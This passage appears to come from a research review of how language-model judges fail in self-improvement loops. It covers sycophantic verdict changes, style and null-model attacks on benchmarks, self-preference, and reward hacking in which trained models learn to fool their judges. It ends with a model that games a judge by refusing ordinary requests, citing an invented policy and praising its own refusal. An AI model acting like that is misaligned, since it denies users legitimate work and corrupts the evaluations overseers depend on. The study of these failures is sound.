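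The evidence for this asymmetry is thin, because it comes from one small judge and one skewed set of examples in each direction. The set with three acceptances also contained a different mix of question types. Still, Ahmad and colleagues point out that developers usually choose good answers as examples, which produces the harmful skew. A self-improvement loop that reused its accepted answers as examples for the judge would produce the same skew automatically.

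Telling judges the consequences of a verdict can also make them more lenient. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight judges whether each of 1,520 fixed responses was safe. The responses ranged from harmless to plainly dangerous. In some trials, the researchers also told the judges that models with low scores would be retrained or permanently shut down, or that models with high scores would be deployed to millions of users.

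The judges called fewer responses unsafe under all three warnings, but the effect was small. Gupta and colleagues report average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, while averaging their full results over the two safety benchmarks gives about 1.6. The largest drop on those benchmarks, from 33.1% to 23.3%, occurred when a DeepSeek-R1 judge assessed subtly harmful responses. Some of that drop may be chance, since it covers only 150 responses and this judge's verdicts varied somewhat at random. It also occurred under the promise of a wide release, when a cautious judge would have been stricter, so reluctance to have another model shut down can't be the full explanation. A keyword search of the same judge's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so a developer who read it would have had no sign that the warning mattered.

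### Giving in to pushback

Research on sycophancy began with chatbots, which often drop an answer when a user disagrees with it. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, cites work by Sharma and colleagues, first released in 2023, as showing that human preference data drives this behavior by rewarding models for giving in. The same models are now used as judges, so later studies have examined whether the behavior carries over to judging.

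Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, separated the effect of a bare assertion from the effect of an argument. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions and collected cases in which another model had chosen a different answer. The first model was right in about half of these cases, and whenever it was wrong, the rival answer was correct. Kim and Khashabi then presented the rival answer in several ways and recorded how often the model adopted it:

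| How the model received the rival answer | All cases | Its own answer was right | Its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a user's assertion, such as "The answer should be C" | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |
| With full reasoning and a formal request to assess it | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Without reasoning, but with the same formal request | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| Side by side with its own answer, for the model to judge | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% |

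The user's assertion and the formal request without reasoning both contained only the rival answer, but the assertion succeeded 60 points more often. This suggests that the models were yielding to the user rather than to evidence, though some may have treated "The answer should be C" as an instruction. Adding reasoning to the formal request made the models more likely to give up wrong answers, but it also raised the share of right answers they abandoned from 16.4% to 45.2%.

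The models were best at telling right answers from wrong ones in the side-by-side format, which is closest to the work of a judge in a loop. They adopted the rival answer 24.6 percentage points more often when their own was wrong than when it was right. The gap was about 17 points when a user asserted the rival answer. Even in the side-by-side format, they gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 31% of cases.

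*Jagged Judges* tested nine leading models as judges of safety, toxicity, political responses and whether a text was AI-written. The researchers chose items on which judges were likely to be uncertain. They first recorded each judge's verdict without pressure, then measured how often it changed. Repeating the request or making trivial changes to the prompt altered only 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

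Disagreement changed many more verdicts. The researchers expressed mild doubt, offered a counterargument, cited an expert, or falsely claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed. Judges kept about 73% of their verdicts after the first claim about reviewers, compared with about 80% after the first use of each other tactic. When another language model argued with the judge for ten turns, adapting its arguments to the judge's replies, the average share of verdicts that changed ranged from 62% to 91%, depending on the task.

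A judge that gives consistent verdicts when a test is repeated may still change them when challenged. Claude Opus 4.6 changed 2% of its verdicts under repetition and trivial changes, the lowest share among the nine judges, but 44% under sustained challenge. The first challenge changed an average of 32% of GPT-5's verdicts and 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's across the four scripted tactics.

When judges in *Jagged Judges* changed their verdicts and the correct verdict was known, they went from right to wrong far more often than from wrong to right. Kim and Khashabi, by contrast, found that models were more likely to give up wrong answers than right ones. The difference is partly due to the studies' designs. A judge that is usually right has more right verdicts than wrong ones, so if it changes them indiscriminately, it will introduce more errors than it corrects. Kim and Khashabi balanced right and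 wrong starting answers, and they supplied the correct alternative whenever the model started out wrong.

In most self-improvement loops, the judge grades an answer once, without any rebuttal. The results on repeated pressure apply more directly to systems where an agent can reply to its reviewer or request another review.

### Claims and style in a single reading

An answer can influence a judge without any conversation, through what it claims or how it sounds. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) tested both. Judges compared two answers to a question, one known to be better, and then saw the same pair with a change that should have made no difference. Some pairs came from existing preference datasets, which label the better answer. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the others so that both answers were correct but one was clearer.

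Judges sometimes give different verdicts when given the same prompt twice. Lukassen and colleagues therefore subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the effect they measured. They called a judge biased only if the remaining effect was clearly larger than 5 verdicts in 100.

By that standard, none of the five language models from 2026, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, was biased by a claim that up to 90% of people preferred the worse answer. Attaching a famous model's name to the worse answer didn't bias them either. The older bias of favoring an answer because of its position had also largely disappeared. Swapping the two answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024.

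Style still affected the five judges. When the researchers padded the answers or rewrote them in an emotional tone, the judges' average accuracy fell from 94–98% to 77–84%. The judges tended to mark down padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded. Attaching an invented citation to the better answer also changed their verdicts.

Some of these reactions may be reasonable. An emotional rewrite can make an explanation less clear, and a judge may be right to penalize an implausible citation. But a bias against a style can inflate a loop's score as easily as a bias in favor of one, because the loop could learn to remove whatever the judge penalizes without improving the substance of its answers.

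The study also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. They cost about 37 times less than the 2026 language models, which makes them attractive for loops that need many verdicts. All eight were biased by the order of the answers, and five by the claimed majority. Two of them are built on Qwen3.8-27B. They changed 26 and 27 verdicts in 100 beyond chance under the claimed majority, while Qwen3.8-27B changed 6. A developer who replaces a judge with a cheaper one built on the same model therefore can't assume that earlier test results still hold.

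Invented reviewers swayed judges more in *Jagged Judges* than claimed majorities did in the October test, possibly because the tests were designed differently. In *Jagged Judges*, the reviewers challenged a verdict that the judge had already given, on items chosen for their uncertainty. In the October test, the claim was one sentence in a prompt that asked for a fresh comparison. Kim and Khashabi's results suggest that models hold up better when they compare two answers than when someone disputes their own. The October test and *Jagged Judges* also used different models, so we can't tell how much of the improvement is due to newer judges.

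### Answers with no relevant content

Language-model judges have also given high marks to text that doesn't address the question at all. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that returned the same irrelevant response to every question. It had a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, even though that benchmark corrects for the length of answers. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced.

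The researchers designed the response to exploit the judges, so the result shows how badly these benchmarks could fail under attack, not how they score ordinary poor answers. Still, it means a high score doesn't prove that a system understood the questions. Judges have improved since then, but Lukassen and colleagues compared only answers with real content, so their results don't settle whether an irrelevant response could still win.

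### Why a static test is not enough

A judge's false-positive rate can change with the set of answers it grades. Sun and colleagues showed this with a set of 284 difficult runs, drawn mostly from those on which the human labelers had disagreed. With the same prompt, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 20% of the failed runs in the full collection but 56% of those in the difficult set. The best judge was right on 69.7% of the difficult runs, about the same accuracy as rejecting every run would give.

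A self-improvement loop favors versions of a model whose wrong answers the judge accepts, so it can make such answers more common. A false-positive rate measured before the loop runs will then be too low.

This also undermines attempts to correct the score. Jain and colleagues used human labels for five models to estimate each judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, then used those rates to calculate the share of valid comments from the pass rates. Their largest error was 1.2%. The method assumes that a judge's true-positive and false-positive rates are similar whichever model wrote the comments, which is plausible when nobody has tuned those models to score well with the judge.

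Suppose instead that a loop raises the judge's false-positive rate from 75% to 85%, while the true-positive rate stays at 96% and the share of valid comments stays at 80%. The pass rate rises by 2 points, from 91.8% to 93.8%. A correction that still uses the old rates would estimate the share of valid comments at (0.938 − 0.75)/0.21, or about 90%, which is 10 points too high.

A static test can identify judges that are too lenient to use, but a good result doesn't show that a judge will stay reliable in a self-improvement loop. Testing that requires an experiment in which the answers adapt to the judge while a separate check tracks their true quality.

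## Tests of judges: preference for their own and related models' answers

Self-improvement loops often use the model being improved, or a close relative of it, as the judge. *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, for example, uses the model itself. Such judges may show self-preference, a tendency to rate their own output above equally good output from others.

If a judge favors its own writing by a fixed amount, that bias cancels out when the loop compares two versions of the same model. The bias matters when one version resembles the judge more than the other. A loop that collects proposals from several models will tend to keep the judge's own. Training a model on answers the judge likes may also make the model write more like the judge, which would increase the bias from round to round. Any comparison with an outside system, such as a win rate against a competitor's model, includes the full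 bias.

### Telling bias from merit

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. If it picks its own answer in 70% of pairs, that is no evidence of bias unless we know how often its answer was better. Researchers therefore need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge, and their estimates of self-preference depend heavily on which measure they choose.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, defined the bias as a judge scoring its own text higher than another text that human annotators consider equally good. Their main evidence, however, came from comparing judges with each other. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized news articles, and each then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person. If two judges agreed about the quality of their summaries, their confidence in their own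 would add up to 1. For example, if one judge favored its own summary at 0.6, the other would favor its own at 0.4. The sums were above 1, so each judge in a pair favored its own summary more than the other judge did, but determining which judge was wrong would require human ratings.

The researchers suspected that judges favor their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others 73.5% of the time. Extra training raised this ability above 90% in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and self-preference rose with it. In another test, the researchers labeled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labeled as their own on one of the two news datasets, but the swap made no clear difference on the other.

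Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed familiarity as a simpler cause. A text's perplexity measures how improbable it is according to a model, and a model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model. They compared people's votes between two chatbots' answers with the verdicts of six open models on the same conversations. Four of the six favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and for those four it made little difference whether the answer was their own. Such a judge can favor its own writing without recognizing it, and will also favor any model that writes similarly.

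In the same study, GPT-4 had a bias score of 0.52, the highest of eight judges. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer, and the score is the difference between these rates. The score is hard to interpret because people make mistakes when they vote and GPT-4's answers won 88% of these votes.

Suppose GPT-4's answer is truly better in 95 of 100 pairs and people vote wrongly 10% of the time. They will prefer the other answer in 14 pairs and be mistaken in about two thirds of those. A perfect judge would agree with them in only 32% of the 14 pairs and 99% of the rest, so it would get a bias score of 0.67 without being biased. The researchers also couldn't test whether familiarity explains GPT-4's score, because they couldn't obtain its perplexities.

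### Questions with checkable answers

Human votes are unnecessary when a program can check the answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 open models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Each model then judged its own answers against those of seven other models. They focused on pairs with exactly one right answer, where a judge's preference for its own answer is justified if that answer is right and harmful if it is wrong.

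Most of the self-preference was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B favored its own answer in mathematics, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose exactly one answer is right in each of 100 pairs, and the judge's own answer is the right one in 96. If it chooses its own answer in all 96 and in 86% of the other four, it is correct about 96.5% of the times it favors itself.

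The four exceptions are the cases a self-improvement loop has to learn from, because a better answer exists in them. Stronger models generally did worse on these cases. In mathematics and general knowledge, the more accurate a model was on the task, the more it tended to favor its own wrong answers.

### How much of the effect is error on hard questions

Questions that a model answers wrongly are usually hard for it, so it may misjudge any model's answers to them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies counted such errors as self-preference. Its control keeps the judge, the question and the better answer the same, but replaces the judge's own inferior answer with another model's inferior answer. If the judge chooses the substitute just as often, the mistake did not depend on who wrote the answer.

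On mathematics questions that it had answered wrongly, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answer an average probability of 54.1% of being the better one. It gave other models' wrong answers about 34%. Only the difference, 20 percentage points, counts as self-preference under the control. These are some of the results:

| Judge and task | Inferior answers tested | Average vote for its own inferior answer | Excess over other models' inferior answers |
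|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 20 | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, general knowledge | 50 | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 50 | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 58 | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, general knowledge | 210 | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 59 | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The study reproduced four earlier experiments with 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Half of the results lost statistical significance.

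The 10.4% understates the problem for some judges because it averages the reductions across judges and tasks. Some reductions exceeded 100%, meaning the judge rated its own wrong answers below other models' wrong answers, and these cases offset the judges that still favored themselves. For Qwen2.5-72B, between 31% and 40% of the original effect remained in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, although each figure is based on 50 wrong answers or fewer. In general knowledge, 7 of the 11 judges still showed a significant preference for their own answers, and larger models still tended to show a stronger preference.

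The control also has a weakness, because two answers that both lose to the same rival may still differ in quality. In the news summaries, the substitutes for GPT-4's inferior answers came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which may have written better summaries than GPT-4 even when they lost. The negative result for GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence that it is biased against itself. The researchers' conclusions stayed the same, though with more uncertainty, when they used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, or only those from models of similar overall accuracy.

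In a self-improvement loop, a wrong answer that beats a right one corrupts the selection whatever the reason, so the dispute over why judges make this error matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If the judge favors answers because it wrote them, a different judge of equal ability would remove the error. If the judge fails because the question is hard, another judge helps only if it doesn't fail on the same questions.

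### Objective criteria don't remove the bias

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins tested whether the bias disappears when a judge only has to check clear facts. They used 12 models as both writers and judges. One benchmark, IFEval, contained instructions such as "no commas". Another, LiveCodeBench, contained programming problems with tests that each solution had to pass. The judges decided whether an answer met each criterion, and a program checked whether it actually did.

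For each judge, the researchers divided the false-positive rate on its own answers by its average false-positive rate on answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, however lenient the judge is in general. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two were statistically distinguishable from 1.

The programming results were much more extreme. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but when its own code failed 337 tests, it wrongly marked 128 of them (38%) as passed. That rate was about 20 times the 1.9% for unrelated models' code.

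GPT-5's failures may be harder to spot because its code is better. To check this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. The ratio fell to between 5 and 12, depending on the other model. Hard questions therefore explain part of the effect here too, but they leave a large part unexplained.

The size of the ratio is uncertain. The benchmark has about 32 tests per problem, so the 337 failures could come from a dozen or so problems that GPT-5 misread. If it misreads a problem when writing the code, it may misread it the same way when judging, and so wrongly pass many of the failed tests for that problem. The reported error margins treat the tests as independent, so they are too narrow if the failures cluster this way.

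The researchers also examined HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, using a majority vote of five judges as the reference. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 inflated its own score by 4.6 points out of 100, and the small Gemma 4B inflated its own by nearly 11. Other judges showed no bias or were biased against their own answers. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, wrongly credited its own answers less often than those of unrelated models.

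This study also reopened the question of what causes the bias. Among nine open models on the programming tests, the ratio was 1.88 for answers that a judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. The bias persisted among answers of similar perplexity, whereas the familiarity explanation predicts that it would disappear. But on IFEval, recognition made little difference. Recognition and familiarity may both contribute, to degrees that depend on the task.

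### Does a more capable judge favor itself less?

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared 20 models on 100 mostly open-ended requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all 2,000 answers. The researchers counted two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale.

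Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, seeing every pair in both orders. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its self-preference was 30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%. Overall, eight models favored themselves, nine favored others and three were close to neutral.

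The bias had no clear relation to the quality of a model's own answers. Of the thirteen models that could reliably pick the better of two very unequal answers, six favored themselves, four favored others and three were close to neutral. The paper suggests that more capable models can be more biased, a point repeated in news coverage such as Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). The mixed results support the weaker conclusion that capability doesn't remove the bias.

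Even these estimates may include ordinary matters of taste. The two scoring models agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.66. When three experts grouped difficult pairs by quality, their classification matched the automatic one 79.8% of the time. The baseline also comes entirely from other models' answers, so a judge that likes long answers, whoever wrote them, will appear to prefer itself if its own are unusually long and to be biased against itself if they are short.

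These results are compatible with those of Roytburg and colleagues, because one study measured how judges treat their own inferior answers and the other measured how they choose between answers of similar quality. In both studies, some judges clearly favored their own answers and others did not, so an average over many models is a poor guide to how the judge in a particular loop behaves.

Reasoning before the verdict doesn't reliably reduce self-preference either. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found the benefit inconsistent when they applied their control, and Qwen judges tended to favor themselves more after reasoning. Pombal and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 84% of IFEval criteria correctly by default and 92% at each of three reasoning settings. Its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6, although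 the margins of error overlap. It made fewer mistakes with reasoning, but a larger share of them seem to have favored its own answers.

### Relatives and descendants

A developer who replaces the judge with another model from the same family may keep much of the bias. On the programming tests, GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code came from GPT-oss-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, as when it came from unrelated models. With GPT-oss-120B as the judge, the ratio was about 9 for GPT-5's code and 6 for its own. Bias toward related models may not explain all of the difference, because GPT-5's mistakes may be harder to detect. Some families showed no such effect. On HealthBench, the two Llama judges graded each other's answers more strictly than those of unrelated models.

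Models with different names and developers can be related through their training data. Many developers train models on text written by a stronger model. Li and colleagues introduced the term "preference leakage" in 2025 for the resulting bias of judges toward models trained on data they generated. According to Tech Times, this bias can arise when the judge and the data generator are the same model, when one descends from the other, or when they belong to the same family.

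Familiarity could plausibly explain preference leakage, since a student model that imitates its teacher's style will produce text to which the teacher assigns a high probability. Outsiders can seldom rule preference leakage out, because most developers don't disclose where their training data came from. A self-improvement loop that trains a model on its judge's writing makes that model the judge's student. If the student becomes more like the judge each round, its score may rise even when its answers are no better.

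Unrelated judges can share mistakes too. Goel and colleagues reported in 2025 that models' errors are becoming more similar as the models become more capable. Pombal and colleagues measured the overlap among five judges from different families by looking at criteria that every answer had failed. Any acceptance was then a mistake, so agreement between the judges beyond chance could come only from shared errors. Their agreement was 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on the programming tests, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The IFEval figure is based on only 60 cases and the programming figure on 1,850, where a case is one answer checked against one criterion. Because each of the 12 models' answers counts as a separate case, the 60 cases cover only about five criteria.

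Combining judges still has some benefit when overlap is moderate. A majority vote of the five lowered the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20 to about 4. On IFEval, the vote produced no statistically clear reduction for any of the five judges.

### What nine votes are worth

A cheaper way to form a panel is to ask the same judge several times. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested such panels on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. They let each judge's output vary between attempts and estimated how strongly the errors of its repeated votes were correlated. The correlation between votes from the same judge was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 judges of different sizes and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax judges.

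With a correlation of 0.944, a second vote from the same judge rarely adds anything. If a judge is right on 80% of items and its first vote on an item is wrong, the probability that its second vote is also wrong is 0.2 + 0.944 × 0.8, or about 96%.

The same correlation determines how many independent votes a panel is worth. When *n* votes have equal variance and every pair has a correlation of *ρ*, their average varies as much as the average of

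*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent votes. With nine votes and a correlation of 0.944, this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.944), or 1.05. Nine votes from a Qwen3 judge therefore cost nine times as much as one and give about 5% more information. More votes barely help, since the formula never exceeds 1/*ρ*, which is 1.06 here. For the MiniMax judges, nine votes are worth about 1.4.

The observed accuracies fit this calculation. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right on 46.3% of the pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. For panels of repeated votes on LLMBar, predictions typically missed the observed accuracy by 7.8 percentage points when they assumed independent errors and by 0.8 when they included the correlation.

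Panels of different models also did worse than independent judges would be expected to. If the overlap of 0.15 to 0.31 among the five families is treated as a correlation, nine judges would be worth roughly 2.6 to 4 independent ones. That is better than repeating one judge, but the formula describes only how much the panel's average varies, and voting can't remove an error that all the judges share.

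## Experiments that train a model against a judge

Researchers test whether a judge stays reliable in a self-improvement loop by training a model on the judge's scores and tracking the true quality of the model's answers with a separate check. They began with reward models, before it was common to use language models as judges.

### True reward rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a model can optimize against a learned score before its answers get worse. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the large one would choose. They then tuned a language model's answers to score well with a small reward model and used the large one to check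 whether the answers had improved.

They tuned the answers in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Either way, the answers drift from what the original model would have written. Gao and colleagues measured this drift as a distance *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how much two probability distributions differ. As *d* grew, the small reward model's score kept climbing, but the true reward *R*, measured by the large one, rose and then fell:

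best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The constant *α* sets how fast true reward rises at first, and *β* sets how strongly the curve bends down. For best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). With invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, true reward peaks at *d* = 2, reached by picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 would raise the small reward model's score further, but the gain in true reward would fall to two thirds of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

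Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may be better within the usual range, and a reward model that has learned this will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Ordinary scoring noise can't explain the downturn, because in the normal model behind the winner's curse, a fixed share of the winner's lead is real, so more selection always brings some real gain.

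Larger reward models and more training data both postponed the downturn. A penalty for drifting from the original model worked like stopping training early and didn't raise the true reward available at a given distance from it. Since the "true" reward came from another reward model, the experiment doesn't capture any difference between that model's scores and what people want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same curve for direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains directly on pairs of answers without a reward model, making the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls Gao and colleagues' curve the closest earlier measurement, but notes that they gave no formula for how it depends on the amount of preference data.

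A judge's scores can also diverge from human scores without any training. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had GPT-3.5 grade 23 college application essays and suggest improvements. A second copy of GPT-3.5 rewrote each essay, and the two copies repeated this five times. Three people graded every version by the same rubric. The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which stalled and then fell in the last round. The exception was grammar and punctuation, where the human scores also rose steadily.

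The inflation depended on which earlier drafts the judge had seen. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one essay at a time and no earlier drafts, gave marks close to the human ones. When the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts, the gap between the judge's marks and the human marks was no longer statistically significant. With GPT-4 in both roles, the judge's marks were still too high, but the human marks also rose in the later rounds.

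### Training a model on its own verdicts

Zhou tested the full loop, in which a model trains on its own judgments without an answer key. The main runs used Qwen3-4B, with the answer format that leaves little room to reason. Each round had four steps:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions.
2. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 1 without a reference answer and accepts those that score at least 0.5.
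3. For each question with both kinds of verdict, an accepted answer and a rejected one form a pair.
4. DPO trains the model on the pairs.

The separate check covered 1,319 questions not used in training and compared the final answers with a key that neither the model nor the judge had access to. Over two rounds, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8% while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%, so the loop was self-confirming in the strict sense. These figures are averages over three runs that differed only in random seed. In runs of five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy remained flat.

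Because the judge and the model share weights, training could have made the judge more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou had the original model grade the new answers. On a sample of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. The judge was the same both times, so the answers must have become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted from after training were shorter on average than those from before, and were neatly laid out but had incorrect arithmetic.

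A control experiment used the same algorithm and data but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. The gap between pass rate and accuracy then changed by less than a point, so training on the judge's verdicts had caused the inflation. But accuracy rose by only 3 points in the control, so this training method produced little real progress even with a perfect reward. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a judge would have undermined a larger gain.

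Other judges also fell for the new answers, although the model had never trained against them. The table gives results from one run:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama unanimously | 43.8% | 55.2% |

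The panel's 55% comes from the run with the smallest effect. Averaged over all three runs, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted unanimously rose from 44% to 65%. Llama's false-positive rate rose the least, but Llama also accepted fewer right answers, 65% instead of 75%. That left it only 8 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

Using the unanimous panel of three judges as the training reward made the problem worse. The panel accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 73% after. A Qwen3-14B judge that wasn't used in training also accepted more of them, rising from 56% to 85%, while the model's accuracy didn't change. Zhou's argument about voting predicts this result if the judges all respond to how plausible an answer looks.

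Selection can produce a similar gap without training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, judge them, and submit one that it had accepted. With a single program per problem, the model's own pass rate was 20 points above the share that passed hidden tests. With 16 to choose from, the gap was 59 points. Some of that growth was unavoidable, since one mistaken judgment among 16 programs can let a wrong one through. But choosing from 16 programs instead of one raised the share of submissions that passed the hidden tests only from 27% to 29%.

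Zhou also repeated the training loop with Gemma 3 12B as both model and judge. In three of five runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no clear change in accuracy. In the other two, it didn't rise. All five runs used the same settings, so the difference was due to chance. The inflated runs produced much longer answers, and the share cut off at the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. With Qwen, the wrong answers that the judge accepted had become shorter, so a developer can't rely on answer length as a warning sign.

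### Making the judge answer first

Even when told to recompute the solution before scoring, the Qwen3-4B judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers after training. Zhou cut the false-positive rate to 1.2% by making the judge write down its own answer first and accept only a match, even when it could see the candidate answer. Under the same rule, a Llama judge that had barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones accepted only 3.5% of the wrong answers.

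Zhou then used a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge had to solve the problem before seeing the candidate answer. In three Qwen runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. In three Gemma runs, with Qwen3-4B as the judge, the false-positive rate stayed at about 0.5%. The stricter version prevented false progress, but accuracy stayed flat in both sets of runs.

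Part of the improvement may come from letting the judge write more. In the Gemma runs, the judge that solved problems first could write up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) with reasoning switched on, while the ordinary judge was limited to 256.

The repair fails when the judge can't solve the task. When Qwen3-8B answered the programming problems itself before judging, the gap for the best of 16 programs fell from 38 points to 23. With Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 points to 64. Qwen3-14B did no better than the 8B model.

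The mathematics runs were unusually favorable because Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as a judge but only about 20% in the restricted format it had to use as a contestant. A loop that already lets its model use its full ability does not have this gap.

The restricted format also limits how far the main result applies to ordinary loops. Zhou used it to keep accuracy low. When the Qwen models could reason step by step, they solved 76% to 88% of the problems, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy where Qwen3-4B scored 89%, the judge's estimate was slightly below the true accuracy. All the models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

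When few answers are wrong, the gap has to be small even if the judge is lenient. In one run with step-by-step reasoning, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training. Low accuracy also occurs without an artificial format. Qwen3-1.7B could reason freely on the programming problems but solved only 30% of them, and its pass rate was already 27.5 points too high before any training or selection. Larger models would solve more of these problems, but developers will use them on harder ones.

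### Judges that reason

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring is harder to exploit. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality. It gave scores from 0 to 9 to answers to a wide range of requests, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to reproduce those scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while the others first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. Each judge then supplied the rewards for training another model, and gpt-oss-120b graded that model's answers to 1,000 requests kept out of training.

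With the judges that didn't reason, the results followed the curve that Gao and colleagues had found. The scores from those judges climbed, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while gpt-oss-120b's scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. With the reasoning judges, gpt-oss-120b's scores kept rising as well, fastest after 700 to 1,000 training steps.

When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that one of the best-scoring models, a Llama with 8 billion parameters, had learned to refuse ordinary requests. Asked for a 350-word essay on which habits to change to succeed, it claimed that platform policy prohibited writing text. It then inserted a line suggesting that the response was over, added a note praising the refusal, and invented a policy that banned exactly this request. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the 100 or so answers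 they inspected.

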